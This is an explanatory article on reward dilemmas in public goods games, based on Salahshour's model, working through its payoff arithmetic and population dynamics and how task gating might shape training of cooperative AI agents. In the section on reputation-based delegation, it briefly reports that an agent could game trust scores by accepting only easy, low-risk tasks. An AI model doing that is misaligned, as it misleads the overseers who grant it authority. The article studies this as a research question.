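# Reward dilemmas in public goods games and the training of cooperative AI agents

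## What is a reward dilemma, and how could one arise in training AI?

In game theory, a reward dilemma is a situation in which agents earn entry to a second joint project by cooperating in a first, and the second benefits them only if enough of those who enter cooperate again. Salahshour (2021) introduced the term in *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* for a mathematical model of evolving populations. The model represents cases in which cooperating signals merit or brings status, making others more willing to deal with the cooperator later. AI developers create a similar structure whenever an AI system's conduct on one task determines which task it gets next. How similar the two are depends on the model's assumptions about the game and how behaviour spreads, and on how AI systems learn.

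### The public goods game

Both undertakings in Salahshour's model are public goods games, which economists and biologists use to study the conflict between private and common interest. Each of g players may pay a cost c into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by an enhancement factor r and splits the result equally among all g players, including those who paid nothing. Players who pay are said to cooperate, while those who keep their money are said to defect, or free ride.

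In a game with ten players, a contribution cost of 1 and an enhancement factor of 1.8, one player's contribution becomes 1.8 and is split equally, so each player receives 0.18. The contributor loses 0.82 overall, while the group as a whole gains 0.8. If all ten contribute, each gains 0.8, but a player who withholds while the other nine contribute gains 9 × 0.18 = 1.62. Whatever the others do, a player is better off withholding by 0.82, which is c(1 − r/g) for cost c, enhancement factor r and group size g. Individual and group interests conflict only when r is between 1 and g. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, so nobody should contribute. Above g, contributors get back more than they put in, so self-interest is enough to make them contribute.

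People do not play quite as this arithmetic suggests. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recounts that in laboratory experiments, contributions usually start fairly high and fall as the group repeats the game. Researchers now run the same game with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes groups of ten such agents with an enhancement factor of 3, so each agent gets back 0.3 of every token it contributes. The agents still have an incentive to free ride, though a weaker one than with a factor of 1.8.

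Suppose ten AI coding agents work for one company, each on its own program, and all rely on a shared test suite, a set of automatic checks that catch errors before the code is released. Each agent can spend one unit of effort writing tests for the suite or keep that unit for its own program. A unit spent on tests later saves 1.8 units of repair work in total, or 0.18 for each agent. An agent that considers only its own program therefore writes no tests, and if all ten do the same, the suite stays empty.

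### Adding a second game

In the reward dilemma, the players who contributed to a first public goods game play a second one among themselves. The two games have separate enhancement factors, r1 and r2. Players who contributed to the first game can contribute again (the strategy C1C2) or free ride in the second (C1D2). An agent that plays C1D2 is an entry-seeker, since it contributes only to get into the second game. Players who defect in the first game keep what they have and don't play the second. Their strategy is written simply as D1, because what they would have done in the second game doesn't affect their payoff.

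Suppose the company in the example lets agents join a joint project, a code library that only members can use, if they wrote tests. Four agents qualify, and r2 is 2. Writing tests left each of them 0.82 worse off than writing none, so an agent comes out ahead only if the project returns more than 0.82 to it.

| Entrants who contribute to the library | A contributor's gain from the library | The same, less the 0.82 for entry | A free rider's gain from the library | The same, less the 0.82 for entry |
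|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.18 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.32 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.32 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| 0 | – | – | 0.00 | −0.82 |

Entry benefits everybody only if all four contribute. Yet any one of them can raise its own result from 0.18 to 0.68 by free riding, which leaves the other three worse off than if they had never written a test. A cash bonus would be worth the same however the winners behaved afterwards, but the value of admission to the library depends on what they do once inside, which is why Salahshour calls it a dilemma as well as a reward. When r2 exceeds g, contributing to the second game is always worthwhile, so entry becomes a dependable prize. Salahshour focuses on the range below that, where cooperation can still survive in the model, at a steady level or in recurring cycles.

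The "shared reward dilemma" is an older, different concept with a similar name. In *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007), an outside body divides a fixed sum equally among all who cooperate, and nobody plays a second game for it.

### How strategies spread in a population

Each of Salahshour's players simply has a strategy, without working through a table like the one above, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. Replicator dynamics are equations that describe this process. A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. In Salahshour's version, a strategy's share in the next generation (before mutation) is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Every player also receives a base payoff of 2 from other activities, which keeps all payoffs above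 zero. If half the population contributes to the first game and there is no second game, the numbers used so far give contributors an average of 1.99 and defectors 2.81. The population average is then 2.40, and the contributors' share drops from 50 percent to about 41 percent in one generation. Cuesta and colleagues give the continuous-time version, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fC − fD), where x is the share of cooperators and fC and fD are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In the public goods game above, fC − fD is −0.82 at every value of x, so the contributors' share shrinks from any starting point. The equations are exact only for an infinitely large population that mixes at random, so Salahshour also simulated finite populations, with 5,000 individuals for the reward dilemma.

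Much of the analysis concerns whether a rare strategy can invade a population. It can if a few players who use it earn more than the residents, who use a different strategy. A lone contributor among defectors ends the first game at −0.82 while the players around it lose nothing, so contributing cannot invade. A lone defector among contributors earns 1.62 while they earn 0.8, so defection can invade. A second game gives the lone contributor another payoff to weigh against the loss of 0.82.

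Copying cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so the model includes mutation. Each of an offspring's two choices flips independently with a small probability, which Salahshour sets at one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. At the higher rate, the child of a parent that defects in both games becomes a full cooperator about once in a million births, which would make the first step slow. But defectors never reach the second game, so selection does not act on their second choice, and they split evenly between those who would have contributed there and those who would not. Half of them are therefore a single flip away from C1C2. Mutation thus maintains a small supply of every strategy, which can spread when conditions favour it.

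### How AI systems learn

Most AI systems acquire their behaviour differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent acts, its surroundings change state, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with higher rewards become more probable. When several agents learn side by side, each agent's reward may depend on what the others do, as in the test-suite example.

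Developers use reinforcement learning on large language models in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *Actor-Curator* (2026) describes the objective as maximizing the expected score over a fixed distribution of problems, where a separate program scores each solution between 0 and 1. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0, the first pair gets +1 and the second gets −1, and the update makes answers like the first pair more likely. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

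Two meanings of "reward" are easy to confuse here. Training reward is the number that a learning algorithm is designed to increase, while the reward in a reward dilemma is admission to another game. A developer can admit an AI system to another task without adding to its training reward.

### Task gating

Task gating is a training setup in which an AI system's behaviour in one task determines which task it gets next. The term can also apply to deployed systems whose record determines their next assignment. Salahshour's model is a special case with two public goods games, in which only those who contribute in the first game can enter the second.

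A developer could copy that case most closely by putting both tasks in a single training run. The ten coding agents would choose whether to write tests, the program running the exercise would send the agents that wrote them on to the library, and the learning algorithm would count each agent's rewards from both tasks.

When a model trains on a series of separate tasks, the curriculum can act as the gate. Developers already use automatic curricula, in which a model's recent results determine what it practises next. In the system of Yu and colleagues, a controller program keeps a running estimate of how useful further practice on each task would be. To calculate it, the controller takes the size of the policy change that the model's answers would cause and multiplies it by a factor that rises or falls with the model's recent scores on that task. For every training example, the controller draws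 a plausible value from each task's estimate and picks the task with the highest draw, so that uncertain tasks still get a turn. The method reached comparable scores with less practice than random selection. According to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), competence and learning progress are the usual signals for such choices. Neither measures contribution to a common good, so a developer who wanted a reward dilemma would have to add that to the controller's formula. Yu and colleagues also trained on reasoning problems that one model answers alone, so there is no group on which to free ride.

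Gating can also apply to versions of a model. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes runs in which 8 or 16 members train in parallel, with members replaced and training configurations mutated at intervals. In *The View from Nowhere* (2026), software agents go through ten generations with two offspring in each, and the agent with the best score on 60 tasks goes on to the final evaluation. The developer drops a version that fails such a gate, so it gets no further tasks. Both methods select on task performance. If the score included work on a shared test suite, and the surviving versions then had to work together, this selection would come close to Salahshour's model.

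Once agents are in use, their track record can decide what work they get. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends using reputation scores to filter the candidates for a task. It also proposes "graduated authority", under which agents with low trust face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while highly trusted agents work almost unsupervised. The paper notes that an agent could game this system by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks to build up its reputation. *DART* (2026) gives a formula for assigning tasks. An orchestrating program scores each agent by adding two terms, the fit between the agent's skills and the task and that fit multiplied by the agent's past trustworthiness, and then subtracting a penalty for current workload. Agents with higher scores are more likely to get the job.

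Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated such a market, with language models bidding for jobs. The platform ranks bids by reputation raised to the power 0.6 times price raised to the power −0.4, with some random noise. An agent with half its rival's reputation must therefore bid about 35 percent of the rival's price to score the same. In the main experiments, a worker received its agreed price regardless of quality, so good work could raise its income only by helping it win later jobs. Gating therefore affects income in this market, but reputation reflects how well an agent served a client, not whether it bore a cost that benefited its competitors. The later jobs are also not public goods games.

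### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have trained AI systems in a reward dilemma. Applying Salahshour's results to AI is an inference from a model of evolving populations and from experiments on similar setups. A direct test would need a shared task in which agents can free ride, a second shared task that admits individual agents who contributed to the first and excludes those who defected, and a learning algorithm that updates the agents based on the results. Existing experiments have some of these features.

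*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents play public goods games, so the first and last of those parts are familiar. Work on language models has looked more at how to bring about cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on four games, including a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The researchers then tried four kinds of remedy. The average rose to between 0.23 and 0.32 when players saw their partners' past conduct, to 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partners, to 0.70 when a mediator could act for them, and to 0.80 when they could make contracts with side payments.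 Defectors stayed in the game under all four remedies. The team also used replicator dynamics to change the mix of models in the population, but did not train any of the models.

Taking agents through a sequence of games has had discouraging results so far. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play progressively harder games, ending in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, another model summarised the strategic lessons, and the experimenters added the summary to the players' instructions. Groups that played the full sequence averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4 percent less than the 211.7 averaged by groups that played only that game. When the experimenters kept the sequence but replaced the lessons with bland advice, the average rose to 251.1. The damage therefore came from the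 lessons, many of which were instructions to expect betrayal. The experiment is good evidence that an early game can affect behaviour in a later one. It provides little evidence about gating, because every player moved on regardless of its conduct and the models themselves did not change.

The closest studies of learning agents are simulations in which cooperation leads to a better game. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), two learning agents play for higher benefits after a round in which both cooperated and for lower benefits after any other round. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a similar pair of learners, whose environment also responds to their actions. In these simulations, the agents' behavior determines which game they play next, but both always move to the same game, so a defector's partner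 also ends up in the worse one. The equivalent in the test-suite example would be to close the library to all ten agents because one of them had written no tests.

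## When does entry to a second game make cooperation pay?

The idea of rewarding contributors with access to later cooperation is older than the reward dilemma, and so is the main objection to it. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) used the idea to explain why people contribute to collective projects. A summary from the US National Science Foundation gives the example of villagers who drain a swamp to limit disease. In the model, villagers who stay at home while the others dig lose their neighbours' help later. The political scientist James Fowler objected in 2005 that some people would dig and accept the help but give none in return, and that cooperation would then break down. Such people are the entry-seekers in Salahshour's model.

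### Mutual aid as the reward

In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, players live in random groups and interact in two stages. In the first stage, each player can give up an amount C to produce a benefit for the rest of the group. The second stage consists of rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one random member needs help, and every other member can give up h to provide help worth b. Everyone knows everyone else's record.

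The strategy that sustains cooperation is called Shunner. A Shunner contributes in the first stage, then helps group members in good standing and refuses to help the rest. People who did not contribute are in bad standing for life. Contributors lose their good standing if they fail to help someone who has it, and they recover it by helping in a later round.

Shunning avoids the second-order free rider problem, which affects most explanations based on punishment. Punishing free riders usually costs the punisher something, so people who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better, and punishment dies out. A Shunner who refuses to help a free rider saves the cost of helping and keeps its good standing.

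Defectors cannot invade a population of Shunners if

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − h) × (1 − we) > C,

where n is the size of the group, e is the chance that intended help fails by accident, and w is the chance that another round follows. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, groups have 100 members, help is worth 2 and costs 1, e is 0.05 and w is 0.95, which makes 20 rounds on average. The left side is then about 17.9, and contributing costs only 5. The benefit of the collective project appears nowhere in the condition. The threat of exclusion could therefore sustain a useless project, or even a harmful one, as easily as a drained swamp.

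Fowler's objection concerned players who contribute first and then withhold help, a strategy missing from the 2004 analysis. Panchanathan and Boyd replied in the same journal, *Nature*, that their original rules already put such a player at a disadvantage. Among Shunners, it would be in good standing for the first round of mutual aid and would gain about 1.9 on average, using the numbers above. It would then lose its standing for refusing to help, and the aid would stop, so it would have given up 5 to gain about 1.9.

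Later work suggests that the objection holds against simpler strategies. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, tested 15 strategies against one another in an extended version of the model. When players looked only at conduct in the first stage, or only at conduct in mutual aid, defectors eventually invaded by way of intermediate strategies that still contributed to the public good. Cooperation resisted rare defectors only when players demanded good conduct in both stages.

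*Linkage Based on the Kandori Norm Successfully Sustains Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Inaba and Takahashi, 2019) describes another weakness of Shunners. Some players may contribute and help reliable helpers, but ignore whether those helpers ever contributed. While everyone contributes, these players behave exactly like Shunners, so selection does not stop them from spreading by chance. Once they are common, people who skip the first stage can invade. In the simulations, Shunners survived when players sometimes failed by accident to contribute or to help, because the two strategies then behaved differently. This was no longer true when players also misjudged what others had done. A stricter rule, under which helping someone in bad standing damages the helper's own standing, survived misjudgements too.

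All these defences depend on repeated rounds and on records of what people do in the second stage, and they do not explain how cooperation begins. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, a few Shunners among defectors give up some of their payoff to contribute and then get help from hardly anyone, so the population keeps defecting. Shunners do no better in a population that practises mutual aid but ignores contributions. They refuse to help the non-contributors around them, who treat the refusals as misconduct and stop helping the Shunners.

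### Salahshour's rules

Salahshour removes the records and the repetition. Each generation splits at random into groups of g players, and the contributors in each group play the second game only once. Nobody can respond to a free rider in that game, and the groups dissolve afterwards.

A player's two choices do not depend on what other players do, and they mutate separately. The model therefore has no built-in tendency for players who cooperate in one game to cooperate in the other.

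A player's payoff depends on its group. Let n be the number of its group-mates who contribute to the first game, and m the number of those who also contribute to the second.

| Strategy | Payoff from the first game | Payoff from the second game |
|---|---|---|
| C1C2 | c·r1(n + 1)/g − c | c·r2(m + 1)/(n + 1) − c |
| C1D2 | c·r1(n + 1)/g − c | c·r2·m/(n + 1) |
| D1 | c·r1·n/g | none |

The first game always divides the pot by g, but the second divides it by n + 1, the number of players who entered it. Most of the model's behaviour follows from this difference. Salahshour calculates a strategy's expected payoff by averaging over every possible group, weighting each by its probability.

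### The entry threshold

Suppose that everyone plays D1 and a single C1C2 player appears by mutation. It loses the usual c(1 − r1/g) in the first game. None of its group-mates contributed, so it enters the second game alone. It pays c, the organiser multiplies the payment by r2, and the whole amount comes back to the only player there. Its gain is c(r2 − 1). The newcomer earns more than the defectors around it if

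c(r2 − 1) > c(1 − r1/g), which simplifies to r2 > 2 − r1/g.

With groups of ten and r1 at 1.8, the threshold is 1.82. (Salahshour's paper prints the cost of the first game as c(r1/g − 1), with the sign reversed, but gives the correct threshold.)

The threshold stays the same when full cooperators are common. If the population contains only C1C2 and D1, everyone who enters the second game contributes to it, so each entrant gains c(r2 − 1) whether two enter or ten. Defectors therefore cannot displace full cooperators directly while r2 is above the threshold.

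The threshold for r2 depends little on how much the first game benefits the group. In groups of ten, raising r1 from 1 to 5 lowers it only from 1.9 to 1.5. Even if r1 were zero, so that contributions to the first game were lost, players would still contribute if r2 were above 2. As in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, the prospect of later cooperation can lead players to meet an entry requirement whether or not it benefits the group.

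### Why cooperation rises and falls

Passing the threshold lets full cooperators spread, but entry-seekers can still invade them. At r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8, each of the three strategies can invade one of the others. The payoffs below include the base payoff of 2.

| Residents | Their payoff | Rare newcomer | Its payoff | Newcomer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2.00 | C1C2 | 3.98 | 1.98 |
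| C1C2 | 5.60 | C1D2 | 6.22 | 0.62 |
| C1D2 | 2.80 | D1 | 3.62 | 0.82 |

A lone full cooperator loses 0.82 in the first game and gains 2.8 in the second. Among full cooperators, an entry-seeker receives nine tenths of 3.8, or 3.42, without contributing to the second game, while the others net 2.8. Once everyone is an entry-seeker, nobody contributes to the second game, so entry is worthless and a player is better off by 0.82 if it defects in the first game.

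Because offspring are proportional to payoff, the table also shows how fast each strategy spreads. Full cooperators nearly double their share every generation while they are rare among defectors. Entry-seekers grow by only about 11 percent per generation among full cooperators, and defectors grow by about 29 percent among entry-seekers.

The order cannot be reversed. An entry-seeker among defectors loses 0.82 to enter an empty second game. A full cooperator among entry-seekers has a payoff 0.62 lower than theirs because it recovers only 0.38 of its contribution to the second game.

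Real populations in the model are mixtures, and two break-even points govern them. The first concerns whether an entrant should contribute. With k players in the second game, a contributor gets back r2/k of each unit it pays. At r2 = 3.8, contributing raises a player's own payoff by 2.8 when it is alone, by 0.9 in a pair and by about 0.27 in a group of three. In a group of four it lowers the payoff by 0.05, and in a group of ten by 0.62. Averaged over random groups, contributing to the second game is the better choice as long as

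r2 > gx / (1 − (1 − x)^g),

where x is the share of the population that contributes to the first game. For r2 = 3.8 and groups of ten, the balance tips when x reaches about 38 percent.

The other break-even point is for entering the second game. An entrant's average gain from that game is c(r2 − 1), or 2.8, multiplied by the share of entrants who contribute. Entry costs 0.82, so the average entrant recovers this cost only if at least 0.82/2.8, or about 29 percent, of entrants contribute.

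When nearly everyone defects, few players enter the second game, and most of the successful entrants contribute, so both entry and the share of contributors among entrants rise. Once more than 38 percent of the population enters, free riding becomes the better choice, and the share of contributors starts to fall. Entry keeps growing until fewer than 29 percent of entrants contribute. Players then do better by staying out, and the second game empties. When entry falls below 38 percent, contributing is again the better choice for entrants, and the cycle can restart.

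### What happens as the second game becomes more valuable

These break-even points show the direction of change at any moment, but not whether the swings continue or die away. Salahshour used numerical solutions and simulations to find out, with g = 10, c = 1 and r1 = 1.8. At r2 = 2, just above the threshold, a small share of full cooperators establishes itself and the population stays steady. At 3.8, the three strategies take turns dominating in an endless cycle. At 8.8, the swings in the equations shrink until the population settles, while the simulated population keeps fluctuating slightly around the same state. At 9.8, the population settles without swinging. None of these outcomes depended on the starting mix of strategies.

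The payoffs imply a balance point at which all three strategies earn the same, whether or not the population settles. The table gives its approximate position, calculated without mutation. At r2 = 3.8, the population circles this point without settling there.

| r2 | Share contributing to the first game | Share of those who also contribute to the second | Average gain per player | Gain if everyone played C1C2 |
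|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 82% | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| 3.8 | 38% | 29% | 0.61 | 3.60 |
| 8.8 | 88% | 11% | 1.43 | 8.60 |

As the second game becomes more valuable, more players pay to enter it, but a smaller share of entrants contribute. At equilibrium, that share is (1 − r1/g)/(r2 − 1), the cost of entry divided by the most that entry could yield. A more valuable second game can have more free riders before entry stops being worthwhile, and free riders keep entering until they reach that limit. At r2 = 8.8, the second game could give every player 7.8, but the average entrant gets 0.82, just enough to cover the cost of entry.

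Salahshour's averages over time show the same trade-off. Contributions to the first game generally increase with r2, although first-game defection has a local peak where the cycles give way to the steady state. Contributions to the second game are highest at a moderate r2. Salahshour tentatively attributes this to crowding. A more valuable second game attracts more entrants, and a larger group is more vulnerable to free riding because each contributor gets back less of what it puts in. The calculation above supports this explanation. As r2 rises from 2 to 8.8, the share of the population that enters grows fivefold, while the share that contributes to both games falls from about 14 percent to about 9 percent.

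The trend reverses as r2 approaches the group size. In a full second game at r2 = 9.8, an entry-seeker earns only 0.02 more than a full cooperator. Selection against contributing is then so weak that mutation turns entry-seekers back into full cooperators faster than selection can remove those cooperators. Salahshour finds more C1C2 and less C1D2 near this limit. Above r2 = 10, free riding no longer has an advantage.

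Salahshour also found cycles over a wider range of r1 and r2 at the lower of the two mutation rates. This is probably because frequent mutation replenishes scarce strategies, so none comes as close to disappearing and the swings are smaller. A high r1 also suppresses the cycles, and the population then settles at a fixed mix of strategies.

### The group of one

Defectors in Panchanathan and Boyd's model can resist rare cooperators indefinitely, while those in Salahshour's model cannot once r2 passes the threshold. This is because a lone entrant in Salahshour's model plays the second game in a group of one. It faces no dilemma, since nobody can exploit it and it gets back its whole multiplied contribution. The first step away from general defection therefore requires no cooperation between players, only a profitable investment open to those who contributed earlier.

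At r2 = 3.8, cooperation would not start if the second game required at least two entrants. A lone full cooperator (C1C2) would lose 0.82 in the first game and have no way to earn it back. Full cooperators would gain from entering only when another was in the same group, and this would happen often enough to make up for their losses only if they were at least about 3.8 percent of the population. If some entrants were free riders, the required share would be higher still. Mutation at Salahshour's higher rate would keep full cooperators at only about 0.1 percent of a population of defectors, so the model would have the same problem as Panchanathan and Boyd's.

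Small groups have the same effect in older models where players can stay out of a public goods game and take a modest fixed income. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) describes a cycle much like Salahshour's. Defectors exploit cooperators, abstaining is best when defectors prevail, and when hardly anyone takes part, small groups can form in which cooperating pays again. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports that researchers named this the Red Queen effect, and describes an experiment in which cooperators, defectors and abstainers coexisted among human players. *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Stock, Valverde and colleagues, 2024) maps how the possible outcomes depend on the multiplication factor and the number of potential players.

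In Salahshour's model, the D1 players are the abstainers, and the 0.82 they save replaces the fixed income. Salahshour adds a link between entry and an earlier act of cooperation. Players enter the second game by contributing to a public good in the first, so even those who free ride in the second game have already helped the group.

### What a second task for AI agents would need

Judging from the model's rules, the group-of-one effect can carry over to AI agents only if the second task is worth doing alone. An agent that turns out to be the only one admitted must gain enough from its own effort to make up for that effort and what it gave up to qualify. Many joint tasks aren't worth doing alone. If the work consists of two agents checking each other's code, a lone entrant has nothing to do, and the developer would need to start with a fair number of agents that already cooperate.

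Each agent's benefit must also shrink as more agents join. Suppose the ten coding agents from the earlier example qualify by writing tests, and the second task is to tune a shared pool of processors. As in Salahshour's second game, the members divide the benefit equally. If one unit of effort frees processor time worth 3.8 units, a single member gets all 3.8, while each of ten members gets 0.38.

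The earlier library example assumed a fixed total benefit to divide, but software can often serve any number of users equally well. Suppose each unit of effort on the library saves every member v units, however many members there are. A lone member would find qualifying worthwhile only if v exceeded 1.82. An author would then recover more than its effort in a team of any size, so nobody would have a reason to free ride. With this kind of benefit, a lone agent can therefore start cooperation only if the second task is no dilemma for anyone.

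Developers could also remove the effect by accident. Training runs often use teams of a fixed size, and developers might naturally fill empty places with agents that qualified in other groups. In a team that always has ten members, when r2 = 3.8, an agent gets 0.62 less by contributing than by free riding, even when very few agents in the population have qualified. Free riders would then have the advantage at every stage, and the phase in which full cooperators outcompete entry-seekers would disappear.

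The value of entry also depends on the stakes of the second game relative to the first. Salahshour assumes that contributions to the two games are the same size. If the contribution to the second were only a tenth of the contribution to the first, a lone entrant would need r2 above 9.2 to come out ahead, instead of 1.82. A brief, low-stakes second task would therefore be a weak reward for a demanding first one, even with a high multiplier.

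A developer might stop free riders from taking over by dividing the qualifying agents into small teams. By the same arithmetic, an agent does better by contributing in any team with fewer than r2 members, so at r2 = 3.8 the developer would limit teams to three. In a team of three where the other two contribute, a free rider gets 2.53 and a contributor 2.80. If a fourth member joins and also contributes, a free rider gets 2.85 and a contributor still gets 2.80. Small teams help only if they can do the task as productively as large ones. They also make the second task a dependable reward instead of a dilemma, so contributing there would be no evidence that an agent would cooperate when free riding would earn it more.

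## What happens if defectors get a second game too?

In the reward dilemma, a player that defects in the first game has nothing to do afterwards. A developer would rarely leave an AI agent idle for skipping a shared task, and would more likely give it other work. If that work is also worthwhile, the agent loses less by defecting, and the incentive to cooperate could disappear. A benefit open only to defectors is called an antisocial reward, and models differ on how much harm it does. Salahshour found that a second game for defectors can raise cooperation in the second stage. By contrast, *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017) found that rewards for defectors can stop rare cooperators from becoming established.

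### Sorting players into two second games

Salahshour's second scenario begins like the reward dilemma, but each group splits in two after the first game. The contributors play a second game among themselves and the defectors play another, with the same enhancement factor r2 in both. Defectors' choice in the second game now affects their payoff, so D1 becomes two strategies. D1C2 players contribute to the defectors' game, and D1D2 players contribute to neither.

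Let n′ be the number of a defector's group-mates who also defected in the first game, and m′ the number of those who contribute to the second. A D1C2 player gets c·r2(m′ + 1)/(n′ + 1) − c from the defectors' game, and a D1D2 player gets c·r2·m′/(n′ + 1). The cooperators' game works the same way, except that players give up c(1 − r1/g) to enter it, while defectors give up nothing to enter theirs.

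Li (2022), in a short review of Salahshour's paper, asked for a comparison with a second game in which cooperators and defectors stay together. The payoffs are enough to predict the result. An undivided group would play two ordinary public goods games. In groups of ten with both factors below 10, players would do better by defecting in both games, and only mutation would keep other strategies in the population. The cooperation in Salahshour's second scenario must therefore come from separating cooperators from defectors.

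The table shows every case in which a rare strategy can invade a uniform population when g = 10, c = 1, r1 = 2.8 and r2 = 4.8. Payoffs include the base payoff of 2.

| Residents | Their payoff | Rare newcomer | Its payoff | Newcomer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1D2 | 2.00 | C1C2 | 5.08 | 3.08 |
| C1C2 | 7.60 | D1C2 | 8.32 | 0.72 |
| C1C2 | 7.60 | C1D2 | 8.12 | 0.52 |
| C1D2 | 3.80 | D1C2 | 8.32 | 4.52 |
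| C1D2 | 3.80 | D1D2 | 4.52 | 0.72 |
| D1C2 | 5.80 | D1D2 | 6.32 | 0.52 |

Full cooperators can still invade a population that defects in both games, and the entry threshold is still 1.72 for these values, because the residents earn nothing from their own second game. In the reward dilemma, defectors could not directly displace full cooperators once r2 was above the threshold. Here a lone D1C2 player can, because it gets a second game even in a group of one. It saves the 0.72 that cooperators give up in the first game, then contributes in the second and gains the same 3.8 as they do.

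### What happens as both second games become more valuable

The reward dilemma's break-even formula for contributing applies to each second game separately. At r2 = 2.4, contributing yields a net gain on average when the player's type makes up less than about 22 percent of the population. The limit is about 48 percent at r2 = 4.8 and 56 percent at r2 = 5.6. These limits help explain what Salahshour found at r1 = 2.8.

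At r2 = 2, the population settles into a steady state in which some full cooperators survive and hardly anyone contributes to the defectors' game. The outcome is much the same as if defectors had no second game.

At r2 = 2.4, the population cycles as it does in the reward dilemma. Salahshour calls this the defective periodic orbit, because cooperation never becomes established in the defectors' game. Contributing to that game would be profitable only if more than 78 percent of the population had cooperated in the first game. As long as defectors contribute nothing to their own game, they gain nothing from having access to it, so the game doesn't weaken the incentive to cooperate.

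At r2 = 4.8, a different cycle appears, called the cooperative periodic orbit, in which many players contribute to each of the second games. At almost any split of the population, at least one type is below the 48 percent limit, so players gain by contributing in at least one game. When the cooperators' game fills up, free riders spread there and its value falls. Players then do better in the defectors' game, where the same thing happens.

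At r2 = 5.6, the swings die away. Without mutation, the payoffs balance when about 44 percent of players are C1C2, 47 percent are D1C2 and 9 percent are D1D2. About 91 percent of players therefore contribute to a second game, whereas only about 9 percent do at the balance point of the reward dilemma with the same factors. The average gain per player is about 4.99, compared with 1.41 in the reward dilemma.

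Salahshour attributes the difference to competition between the two games. If free riders take over one game, players in the other earn more and leave more offspring. Cooperation in the second game keeps rising with r2 in this scenario, whereas in the reward dilemma it peaks at a moderate r2.

First-game cooperation, by contrast, is highest at a moderate r2, on the boundary between the two cycles, and falls beyond that. Once both second games go well, players have little reason to give up 0.72 to enter one rather than the other. In the steady state, roughly 1 − r2/g of the population contributes to the first game, so the share falls from 44 percent at r2 = 5.6 to about 20 percent at r2 = 8. Salahshour saw the same pattern in groups of five and at a lower mutation rate.

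### Two stable cycles

When r1 is low, at 1.8 for example, the defective cycle changes gradually into the cooperative one as r2 rises. At higher values of r1, the change is abrupt and depends on the population's history. Salahshour tested this by raising r2 in small steps from 2.8 to 3.3 and then lowering it again, starting each step from the population's state at the end of the previous one. As r2 rose, the population stayed in the defective cycle until r2 reached 3.08, then jumped to the cooperative cycle. As r2 fell, the population stayed in the cooperative cycle for a while below 3.08, so both cycles are stable over that range. In another region, at high r1, the cooperative cycle and a steady state are both stable.

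The cooperative cycle is fragile where another outcome is also possible. In Salahshour's tests there, random starting mixes led to the other outcome, and even a population already in the cooperative cycle could leave it after a small disturbance. First-game cooperation peaks at the edge of this region, so a developer who tuned r2 to maximise that cooperation would be close to an abrupt change in behaviour.

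### When every defector pays into the pool

Dos Santos and Peña's model builds on *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015). Groups of n players first play an ordinary public goods game. Cooperators then pay into a reward fund shared among the cooperators in their group, and defectors pay into a separate fund shared among the defectors. Contributing costs 1. If a fund has at least two members, each gets a net gain of r2 − 1, regardless of how many members there are. A player who is the only one of its type in the group gets nothing from its fund.

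In groups of ten with r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8, a lone cooperator among defectors loses 0.82 in the first stage and gets no reward. Defectors in other groups gain 2.8, so the cooperator ends up 3.62 behind them. A lone defector among cooperators saves 0.82 but misses the reward of 2.8, so it ends up 1.98 worse off than if it had cooperated. Each type can therefore resist a few newcomers of the other type.

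Cooperators can resist lone defectors if the reward is greater than the cost of contributing, that is, if r2 − 1 > 1 − r1/n. This simplifies to r1/n + r2 > 2, the same inequality as Salahshour's entry threshold. In Salahshour's models it determines whether rare cooperators can invade, while here it determines whether established cooperators can persist. A population of defectors is stable whether or not the inequality holds.

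When both populations are stable, the starting mix decides which type wins. In a large population that mixes at random, the average advantage of cooperating over defecting is

r1/n − 1 + (r2 − 1)[z^(n−1) − (1 − z)^(n−1)],

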